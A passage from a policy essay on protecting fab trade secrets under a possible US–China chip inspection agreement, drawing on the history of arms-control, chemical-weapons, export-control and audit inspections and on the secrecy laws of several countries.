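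The On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American side, put counterintelligence officers on its escort teams and rehearsed what to do if a Soviet inspector asked to defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Ed Curran, a senior FBI agent, was the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, former inspector Scott Ritter recalls in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*. Hercules built a fence two miles long and nine feet high and joined in security training for all its employees, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. In rehearsals at other US sites, the agency's director found too many security people standing too close.

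These measures may have worked, since no resident inspector at either plant appears to have faced a public espionage charge. But espionage was easier to prevent there than it would be in a fab, because the inspectors had no right to enter the building that held the secrets. Hughes Technical Services, a contractor whose parent company was in the defence business, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union could accept this as long as the inspectors stayed at the gate. But TSMC would presumably object to letting in a Chinese inspector whose employer made etching machines.

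The protocol's secrecy rule also protected the host much less than ABACC's does. Inspectors needed permission to disclose what they learned, but their own country gave it. An American who noticed something useful at Votkinsk was free to tell Washington, and was probably expected to. If a US–China agreement copied this rule, an American inspector could lawfully report every serial number at SMIC to the officials who enforce export controls.

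### The argument over an X-ray machine

The worst dispute at either plant was over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine meant to measure the second stage of each missile leaving Votkinsk while the missile was still in its railcar. The Soviet Union had accepted such a machine in the treaty, but the two sides spent more than a year and a half on its design, installation and rules of use.

In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray scanner ready, and Soviet officials objected to how it would store data, to the joint procedures and to its radiation safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they were mainly concerned that it would image more of the missile than was needed to establish its dimensions. The worry was reasonable, because the Americans could identify the missile by measuring one stage, while an X-ray of the whole missile might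 show them how it worked.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. The railcar sat under constant watch in a building in the American compound until the evening of 9 March, when Soviet officials said they were taking it away. They did open the canister when the Americans asked. Two more missiles then left without a scan, and US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

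Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine less effective. The machine was in use by the end of March.

From Washington, it was hard to tell whether a host was protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a banned missile. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that critics of arms control such as Senator Jesse Helms used CargoScan's delays to argue that nobody could verify peace. The right to open canisters kept the dispute from getting worse because it gave the Americans another way to check. Fab inspectors would want a similar fallback for disagreements about an instrument, and both sides would be wise to agree on exactly what it records before it ships.

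The last Russian inspectors left Utah in 2001, when the INF Treaty's 13 years of resident inspections ended. Before the treaty, Senator Orrin Hatch had predicted that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, but Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home* concluded that the treaty had worked. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, saying that a Russian missile violated it.

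In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and its successors. He argues that if researchers develop secure ways to inspect AI chips, any remaining worry about inspectors being physically near secrets would be one that states accepted in nuclear arms control.

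That argument is fairly convincing for data centres, which Baker mainly has in mind, but weaker for fabs. At Votkinsk and Magna, "near" meant outside the fence, but many of a fab's secrets concern how the machines inside run.

### Counting warheads under a cover

Inspectors got closer to the secrets under New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. To show how many warheads a missile carried, the host exposed the missile's front section with a soft cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the host said an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector.

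Covering the warheads worked because the treaty required inspectors to count them, and a cover can hide a warhead's design without hiding its presence. But the cover has to fit fairly closely. Under the earlier START treaty, the United States complained that some Russian covers were so large that inspectors couldn't be sure how many warheads were underneath. A fab that covered its scanners would have to use covers that didn't raise the same doubt.

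The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia said that Western travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, saying it was absurd for the West to ask to inspect Russian bases while it was helping Ukraine attack them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

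None of this shows that the covers failed to protect warhead designs. Putin complained that an inspector's visit might help an enemy hit the base, which no cover over a warhead could prevent. If the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan, both might worry about inspectors for much the same reason, however well the fabs had hidden their recipes.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

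Chip fabs have more in common with chemical plants than with missile bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of private plants that make or use chemicals with both civilian and military uses. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has 193 member states, including the United States and China, and has carried out more than 4,000 inspections at industrial sites.

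Before the convention took effect, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined fears that it would expose chemical companies to industrial espionage. The office found an unavoidable trade-off between gathering enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections.

#### Refusing an inspector

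The OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors, and a government has 30 days to refuse any of them. It can also object to an inspector later, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host can't remove anyone from that team. A government can therefore keep out a person it distrusts only before it knows which plant that person will visit. This seems a sensible way to stop hosts from using objections to delay an inspection.

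The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the president, when deciding whether to object to an inspector, to give great weight to any reasonable belief that the inspector would endanger the country's "national security or economic well-being." No court can review the decision. The economic ground is broad and would plausibly cover a chemist who had just left a competitor of the plant, even if nothing suggested that the chemist was a spy.

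#### What happens during a visit

The company gets a written notice with the inspectors' names and titles. An FBI special agent must accompany each inspection team, except at sites that destroy chemical weapons. The same law bars employees of the federal agencies that enforce environmental and workplace safety rules from the inspections. A plant manager can therefore show inspectors a storage tank without worrying that a regulator will fine the company for a leaking valve. SMIC would want a similar promise about export controls, but the inspectors would be the Americans it was worried about.

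Many sites also have a facility agreement, which lists the areas, equipment, records and samples that inspectors may and may not examine. A company can help prepare the agreement for its own plant. Inspections can't cover research, pricing or most sales data unless the convention requires it.

The convention has more detailed rules for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and the OPCW investigates at short notice. The host may use managed access, letting inspectors in under agreed limits. It can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, switch off displays and log out of computers. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random when it doesn't want to show them all. If the host denies full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is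 complying.

No country appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The most detailed rules for protecting secrets from inspectors who suspect a violation have therefore been tested only in exercises, where nobody was hiding a weapon and the inspectors weren't working for a rival.

American law adds two obstacles. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The U.S. Code also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This second power protects secrets completely, but it would badly weaken a chip agreement if both countries had it, because Beijing could exempt an SMIC fab and Washington would have little basis to object.

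#### After the inspectors leave

The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to classify the information by sensitivity and share it only with staff who need it. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave. The Director-General investigates suspected breaches and can discipline staff or waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission settles disputes between the OPCW and its members.

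A secrecy agreement that ends five years after an inspector leaves the job might be too short to protect a fab. If an OPCW-style inspector had learned the recipe that CXMT allegedly took from Samsung and left soon afterwards, the agreement would have expired before the date prosecutors give for CXMT's mass production. Under the annex, the organisation also isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a secret would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

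The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach concerned its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and did not involve industry. In 2020 an internal inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. The case became public partly because the two inspectors disagreed with the organisation's conclusions and documents reached the press.

There appears to be no public case of an OPCW inspector stealing a company's secrets, and the special commission seems never to have had a dispute to settle. Because this record covers 4,000 inspections, it is stronger evidence than the records of ABACC or Euratom. Even if only one leak in a hundred became known, the same rule of thumb would put the upper limit on the risk of a leak at 3 / (4,000 × 0.01) = 7.5% per visit. This figure assumes that the visits were alike, and many of the plants make ordinary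 chemicals whose production methods are in textbooks. A competitor would gain far more from a visit to a leading-edge fab, so the temptation to steal would be greater.

The United States also requires the president to report to Congress every year on inspections of American sites. The report, part of which is classified, must cover possible industrial espionage, misconduct by inspectors, how many inspectors the United States barred, and any company that claims to have lost a trade secret. This at least gives companies somewhere to complain and requires officials to record their complaints. A fab agreement could easily include the same requirement.

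### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

Scott Ritter, who had been an inspector at Votkinsk as a young Marine officer, later worked for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them.

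Iraq hid weapons and documents, and UNSCOM needed help from foreign intelligence services to find them. These services supplied tips, spy-plane photographs and specialist staff. From 1996, inspectors also carried radio scanners to listen for Iraqi officials moving material before a visit. UNSCOM's leaders approved this eavesdropping, which served the inspections.

In March 1999 *The Washington Post*, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that sent video from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. American agents had worked on the system as UNSCOM technicians. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years, and the newspaper said UNSCOM didn't know about it.

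The extent of the spying is still disputed. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM listen in on Iraq's concealment efforts, but said they did it to support the inspections. Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, accused the United States of taking over the listening operation for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who then led UNSCOM, denied letting any country use the commission to spy. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had used inspections for their own ends, including to learn about Saddam Hussein's movements. Critics also suspected that information from inspections helped choose targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998. That is plausible because UNSCOM knew the sites so well, but hard to establish from public evidence.

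This was military espionage, and there is little sign that anybody wanted Iraq's industrial secrets. The same method would still be a serious danger in a fab. Both countries may want cameras and sensors that send data home, and whoever maintains that equipment could put something else inside it. The INF protocol's checks address this risk directly by letting the host examine incoming equipment. Iraq had lost a war and was in no position to insist on such checks.

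The UN changed how it hired people when it replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The new commission's inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but said he would give them nothing in return. As at Euratom, this made divided loyalty less likely.

### Trade secrets and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch violators.

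The American drug industry had lobbied hard against routine visits, partly because inspectors could expose trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a lot of a valuable protein, and a competitor that got a few living cells could grow as many as it liked. The temperature, nutrients and timing in a fermentation tank can be valuable secrets too. Companies also feared that the public might assume a factory visited by weapons inspectors had done something wrong.

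Several governments tested these fears with trial inspections. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant, Britain ran a series at its own sites, and Britain and Brazil held one jointly. The teams generally reported that managed access could protect commercial information and still let inspectors check a declaration. For example, an inspector might confirm that a tank's size and use matched the company's account without sampling its contents.

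These trials show that the procedures are workable when everyone cooperates. They are weaker evidence that the procedures would stop a hostile inspector from stealing secrets, because the sites had agreed to take part, the governments were on good terms, and nobody on the teams was trying to steal anything. An experienced process engineer might have learned something from the tank that the trial team didn't think to look for.

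Negotiators tried to meet industry's objections by giving hosts a lot of control over access during routine visits. This made the visits less threatening, but it also supported the American argument that inspectors would find little. The protocol failed partly because of industry opposition, but also because the United States wanted to protect its secret research on defending against germ weapons, countries disagreed about export controls, and the Bush administration was sceptical of this kind of treaty.

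The main American chemical trade association, by contrast, helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification. One likely reason is that many of its members sold bulk chemicals made by well-known methods, while a drug company's value could depend on a few secret processes. Leading-edge chipmakers look more like the drug companies, although they have the advantage that a stolen wafer can't reproduce. Still, negotiators who presented TSMC and Intel with a finished inspection plan should probably expect a similar fight.

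### Iran's accusations

Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA's inspectors of helping its enemies. In October 2019 it stopped an inspector at the entrance to its Natanz enrichment plant, saying that a detector had found traces of explosive nitrates on her. Outsiders could not check the alarm. Iran briefly held her travel documents and withdrew her accreditation. The IAEA disagreed with Iran's account and called it unacceptable that Iran had prevented her from leaving.

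In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The agency said they made up about a third of its core group for the country. Iran had the legal right to refuse them without showing that any of them was a spy, and it presented the decision as a response to political pressure from the United States and three European governments. The IAEA lost some of the people who knew Iran's centrifuge plants best.

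The accusations became much more serious in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. Iranian media claimed that the IAEA had passed scientists' names to Israel. They published what they described as captured Israeli documents showing close contact between Israel and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. No independent source appears to have confirmed that the documents are genuine or that they show inspectors leaking names. In July an Iranian member of parliament said officials had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes, but no photographs or test results seem to have followed. By then Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

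Israel could have identified the scientists in other ways, such as through published papers, hacked files or its own agents in Iran. But what happened in Iraq makes the accusation hard to dismiss out of hand, and the IAEA can't easily prove that none of its staff passed on a name. An American or Chinese inspectorate would have the same difficulty if a fab's process turned up at a competitor. Careful records of where each inspector went, whom they met and what they carried would help an honest inspector if both governments kept a copy.

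## What do US and Chinese law and practice allow now?

American officials already visit Chinese factories to check on US exports, and American regulators inspect Chinese accounting firms. These are the closest existing equivalents to fab inspections between the two countries. No Chinese official appears to have a comparable right to enter an American fab. Granting that right would conflict with US export law, and sending Americans into Chinese fabs would conflict with Chinese secrecy law. Fabs in both countries also hold secrets that belong to Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch companies.

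### How the United States checks on its exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, checks foreign buyers in two ways. A pre-licence check establishes whether a buyer is genuine before the goods ship, and a post-shipment verification whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), specialists pick out risky shipments and an export control officer visits the buyer. The specialists rate the result as favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer couldn't finish the check, unverified.

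An officer doing an end-use check at a fab would probably ask to see a particular machine, compare its serial number with the export records and ask what the fab makes with it. Inspectors under a chip agreement would do much the same to confirm the number of scanners. But an end-use check covers only goods under US export rules, so the officer has no right to count Chinese-made etchers or finished wafers.

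BIS has to ask China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and normally sends its own officials along. The 2004 End Use Visit Understanding between the two governments sets the terms, but it is classified, so how much notice it requires isn't public. In practice, Chinese officials have often had weeks of notice, which would be enough time to move a scanner to another building. By comparison, centrifuge plants usually had two hours before inspectors entered the cascade hall.

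The ministry also used to refuse or postpone many visits, blaming Covid-19 restrictions or scheduling conflicts, according to a source quoted in Pan's *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, November 2022). In October 2022, BIS began penalising companies whose government blocked checks. BIS generally begins adding a company to its Unverified List if the host government hasn't allowed a check within 60 days of the request, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, by the law firm Wiley. Companies on this list can't use exceptions to US licensing rules. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS moves the company to the Entity List, and its suppliers then need licences that they may not get.

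Chinese cooperation improved quickly. In December 2022, BIS took 25 parties off the Unverified List after successful checks (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022)). Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the ministry had become "more forthcoming", but that he had seen such changes of attitude before (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). Another senior BIS official was still praising China's cooperation in September 2024 (The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024)). He said the improvement began when China's Covid lockdowns ended, so the new penalties may not have been the only cause.

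Even so, BIS checks very little of what it could. The inspector general's figures cover post-shipment verifications in mainland China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | about 10,300 |

If BIS had chosen which shipments to check at random in 2024, a fab that received 200 shipments that year would have had about a 2% chance of at least one check. BIS targets suspicious shipments, so the chance is higher for a company it already distrusts.

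The table also slightly overstates the work done. Officers never carried out 23 of the 642 approved verifications, and BIS managers didn't notice until the auditors told them. In another 76 cases BIS missed its own deadline for closing the file, half of them by more than about a year. The agency has few people for this work; the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) refers to just nine export control officers overseas. A government that won the right to inspect fabs could likewise fail to use much of it.

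### What happened with YMTC?

The 2022 policy soon affected Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory. On 7 October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on the Unverified List because it couldn't complete satisfactory checks on them. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives several possible reasons for such failures, such as the host government not arranging the visit or the company being unable to present the goods for inspection, but doesn't specify which applied to YMTC.

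A BIS official was due to visit Wuhan, YMTC's home city, in November. Pan does not report that the official entered YMTC's fab, and Estevez later declined to discuss checks on any particular company. On 16 December, 70 days after the first listing, BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), YMTC was listed because it might divert American goods to the Chinese companies Huawei and Hikvision. BIS said the listing was unrelated to a blocked check, although the timing makes it look as though YMTC missed the 60-day deadline. On the same day, BIS moved Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography scanners, from one list to the other, also for reasons it said were unrelated to a check.

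It isn't publicly known whether American officials inspected YMTC. They may have visited and found a problem, or they may never have got in but had enough evidence anyway. A Chinese chipmaker might reasonably conclude that cooperating with a check would not save it from sanctions. Inspectors at SMIC would probably meet more resistance if its managers believed the company would lose its suppliers however well the visit went.

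### On-site reviews at foreign-owned fabs

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Validated End-User programme in June 2007. It let approved buyers in China receive specified equipment without a separate US licence for each shipment. In return, a buyer had to keep records and sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials, a condition that remains in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*.

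Several chipmakers took part in the new programme, but visits also needed the consent of China's government, which had not agreed to them. Until it did, BIS planned to rely on the 2004 understanding. *Export Controls* (2008), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended suspending the programme in China until BIS had an agreement and proper procedures. It noted that the programme's reviews were meant to be broader than ordinary checks, which only verify whether a buyer is using an item for the purpose on its licence.

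The programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008 and recovered after the Chinese ministry accepted site visits early in 2009, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. The January 2009 agreement is also classified. Commerce officials told GAO that they had begun the reviews, but no public record appears to show how many they did or what they examined. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, BIS informs the ministry when it thinks a review is warranted, so these reviews were not surprise inspections either.

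By the early 2020s the programme mattered mainly to foreign-owned fabs, including Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and one in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed all three companies' authorisations from the end of 2025 and estimated that this would add 1,000 licence applications a year. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's fab in Nanjing also lost its waiver.

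Washington then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said it had received one for its Nanjing fab. The programme was still in US regulations in July 2026, but these fabs no longer have the authorisation that came with a promise to allow on-site reviews. The annual licences might include a similar promise, but their terms aren't public. BIS can still request ordinary checks on equipment it has licensed.

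The Korean companies were willing to admit American reviewers because they wanted American machines. The reviewers also worked for a government with no chip company of its own in China. Samsung would presumably have been more reluctant to admit reviewers from the Chinese government, since its competitor CXMT is Chinese, even though Samsung's Xi'an fab is in China.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

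The most intrusive arrangement between the two countries concerns accounting. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. For over a decade, China kept the board from fully inspecting audit firms on the mainland and in Hong Kong, arguing in part that the firms' working papers might contain state secrets.

A US law passed in 2020 provided for a ban on US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

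The agreement's text is confidential, and the two sides described it differently. The PCAOB said it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete working papers without redactions, keep the information they needed and interview the auditors. They could read a few kinds of sensitive information, such as personal data, but not take it away. The Chinese regulator emphasised that its own officials would hand over the papers and take part in the interviews.

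The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. In the autumn of 2022, more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC in Hong Kong. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight, so the access was good enough to reveal poor work. In December the board announced that it had full access and withdrew its earlier finding that China was blocking inspections. It can restore that finding whenever China obstructs inspections, but doesn't appear to have done so. Later inspections reportedly also took place on the mainland.

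China may have protected its most sensitive files by having some companies leave US exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB couldn't inspect their future audits. A fab agreement couldn't allow a similar exit, because the fabs a government most wanted to withdraw would probably be the most important ones to inspect.

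### What could carry over to a fab?

Fab inspectors could have the same right as the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to choose what they inspect. If the host doesn't know which production records they will ask for, it has to keep all of them accurate. A trial period before either government makes concessions would also be sensible, because a confidential agreement that the two sides describe differently doesn't show what access inspectors will actually get.

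Restricted reading rooms would work for some records. An inspector could compare wafer logs with purchases of blank wafers in a room at the fab, then leave without copies. This would stop bulk theft, such as copying a 600-step recipe. It would do little to protect a single valuable number, such as the 40 seconds a particular etching step takes, because an inspector could remember it. Memory is less of a risk in financial audits, because an accountant can't use what they remember about a Chinese company's debts to improve a rival factory.

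The two governments could also send some fab records to a third place, as the auditors did with their papers in Hong Kong. They couldn't send scanners or cleanrooms there, so inspectors would still need to go to the fab, at least to count machines and look for undeclared ones.

An agreement could borrow serial-number matching and automatic penalties for delay from end-use checks. It would have to drop the Chinese ministry's control over scheduling, and any American equivalent, because a host that can put off an inspection for weeks has ample time to shut down a production line, which can be done in an afternoon. The penalties would also need a different basis. The United States got better access from 2022 at least partly by threatening to withhold American goods and investors, which suited arrangements that served American law. Under an agreement with equal rights, each side would have to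 risk losing something, such as its right to inspect the other's fabs.

### When looking at a machine counts as an export

US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a "deemed export". A fab in Arizona would therefore normally need a licence before releasing such technology to a Chinese inspector, and could face heavy fines or prosecution if it didn't get one.

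The rules say that technology can be released through conversation, through documents or through "visual or other inspection". Looking at a machine counts only if it actually reveals controlled technology, meaning information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This distinction allows some of an inspector's tasks and not others:

- Counting scanners and reading serial numbers probably releases nothing, because neither helps anyone make a chip.
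- Total wafer output is probably safe too, though an inspector who combined it with other figures might work out part of the recipe.
- A mask, an unfinished wafer or the settings on a control screen could reveal controlled technology to an expert, even if a layperson would learn nothing from them.
- An engineer who explained why a process step keeps failing could easily release technology.

Whether a visit requires a licence also depends on the fab's process. When BIS imposed its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from many of the new licence requirements. But in September 2024 it added a control on the technology, including process recipes, for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the leading-edge design. Releasing that technology to a new Chinese visitor would require a licence. Intel's latest process in Arizona uses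 these transistors, but TSMC's first fab there uses an older design, so the same tour might require a licence at Intel's fab and not at TSMC's.

American technology companies have employed many Chinese engineers under deemed-export licences. But those engineers live in the United States and work for the company that owns the secret. A Chinese inspector would report to Beijing, so BIS would probably start from a presumption of denial.

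US export rules contain an exception for international inspections, which covers certain exports for official use by the IAEA, Euratom and the OPCW. The exception names these bodies, so a new US–China inspectorate would not qualify unless BIS added it. Even then, the exception deals mainly with the equipment and software that inspectors use, so it might cover a radiation detector but not what an inspector learned from an engineer. A fab would want a new exception for technology released during inspections, with a clear list of what the fab could show inspectors.

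The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write an exception to the export controls quickly. The law behind the controls lets it change the regulations without first asking for public comment, as BIS noted in its 2025 rule. The next administration could cancel the exception just as fast, so a lasting agreement would be safer with an act of Congress.

Fabs that do defence work would be harder to open to Chinese inspectors. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand secure chipmaking for government customers. Separate arms-export rules protect military technical data, and the State Department's policy is to refuse its release to China. Intel might have to keep military production in a separate area that inspectors can't enter, and undeclared AI chips could be hard to find there.

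American inspectors in Shanghai would face legal risks of their own. Since 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have generally needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs. Counting machines probably wouldn't breach this rule, but telling SMIC's staff how to fix a drifting scanner might, even if the advice only got a broken wafer counter working again.

### Chinese secrecy and espionage law

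Chinese law gives hosts and inspectors less certainty about what is secret. The revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, covers scientific, technological and economic matters whose disclosure could harm national security or national interests. Government bodies and organisations under the law must also protect "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Outsiders can't know how much of SMIC's technology the authorities have classified, or might classify during a dispute.

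In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for obtaining state secrets. He had bought a database about Chinese oil wells for the consultancy he worked for. His defenders said that the authorities had classified the information only after he bought it. Asking in advance whether a production log was secret wouldn't protect a chip inspector if the authorities classified it later.

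China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in July 2023, defines espionage to include stealing, prying into or illegally supplying state secrets and other documents, data and materials related to national security or interests. Security officers can inspect electronic devices during an investigation and stop suspects from leaving the country. An inspector's camera or a notebook listing the serial numbers of foreign machines could become evidence.

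Even asking experts questions can lead to trouble with the Chinese authorities. In May 2023, Chinese state television showed security officers raiding offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with paid industry experts, and accused foreign clients of using such services to obtain sensitive information. Inspectors who interviewed fab employees would be doing something fairly similar to what Capvision's clients did. In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage without publishing the evidence. Such secrecy would make a false accusation against an inspector even harder to disprove.

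Chinese data law is a separate obstacle. Under Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law, no person or organisation may give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without Chinese approval. BIS would plausibly count as such a body, since it stressed in its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that its special agents have full law enforcement powers. An inspectorate with no power to prosecute might fall outside Article 36, but sending fab data abroad could still require a government security review if the Chinese authorities considered the data "important".

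China has also been tightening its controls on technology exports. In October 2026 it proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies, some of them in chip design, and immediately began requiring exporters of the listed technologies to register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The law firm says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register. A design review by foreign inspectors could plausibly be one of them.

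Beijing can change its rules to accommodate inspectors when it wants to. After the audit agreement, the securities regulator revised its secrecy rules for companies listing abroad and dropped a requirement that Chinese regulators take the lead in on-site inspections. A fab agreement would also need a list of information that inspectors may lawfully see, approval to send that information out of China, and immunity from arrest for official work. The immunity should protect an inspector who writes down a declared serial number, but China could reasonably expel one who photographed a process recipe.

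### Secrets that belong to companies from other countries

Even if Washington and Beijing changed all of these laws, they would still lack permission to reveal much of what is in the fabs. TSMC developed the processes it uses in Arizona mainly in Taiwan. Samsung's fabs in Texas use Korean technology, and every leading-edge fab in the United States depends on ASML's scanners, which contain Dutch designs and German optics. The circuit designs on the masks belong to customers such as Apple and Nvidia.

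Contracts protect many of these secrets. A chipmaker normally promises to keep its customers' designs confidential, and equipment makers presumably restrict who may look inside their machines. US law could override some of these promises in the United States, but a company that opened its files to inspectors might still face legal claims abroad. An equipment maker such as ASML or a customer such as Nvidia could also reasonably ask for a say in what inspectors see.

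The companies' home governments also regulate transfers of technology. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has made it a crime to pass trade secrets in core technologies to China without authorisation, punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison. A Taiwanese engineer in Arizona who answered a Chinese inspector's question might need protection from prosecution in Taiwan, which the United States can't provide. South Korea requires companies to seek approval for exports of its "national core technologies", or at least to report them, and the Netherlands controls exports of advanced scanners and related technology.

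Taiwan's government would be the hardest to bring in. China claims the island as its territory and would object to treating it as an equal party, while Taiwan would have good reason to refuse terms it had no part in writing. A practical solution might be for TSMC to agree on inspection rules with the US government and get Taipei's approval separately. The Korean and Dutch governments could sign side agreements more openly.

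US law also lets companies seek compensation if a secret leaks. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising confidentiality. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies sue the US government for harm caused by international inspectors, and provides for sanctions on foreign companies that exploit the leaked information.

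Congress could copy that arrangement for fabs, but the sums might be much larger, judging by the losses Korean prosecutors attribute to the CXMT leak. A company would also have to prove that the source was the inspector rather than hackers or former employees, who could have taken the same information.

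## Would the selection rules hold between the US and China?

If Washington and Beijing changed their laws to admit inspectors, they would still have to agree on whom to admit. ABACC and Euratom settled that question among countries that broadly trusted one another. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of ABACC, described easy access to plants and information in a mid-1990s talk that appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. He added that he didn't know what would happen if relations between Brazil and Argentina went bad. The United States and China would start with bad relations, so much of what follows is inference.

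### Could an inspector refuse to spy?

Choosing inspectors carefully helps only if they can refuse to spy for their own governments. Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far this duty goes.

Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, argued that the article is defensive. A critic in The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had conceded that citizens must help with spying, and had left open only when the duty begins. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) also rejected the defensive reading. He pointed to Article 14, which lets intelligence agencies demand help, and noted that the law doesn't explicitly allow anyone to refuse. The authorities can detain or prosecute people who obstruct intelligence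 work, and the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help.

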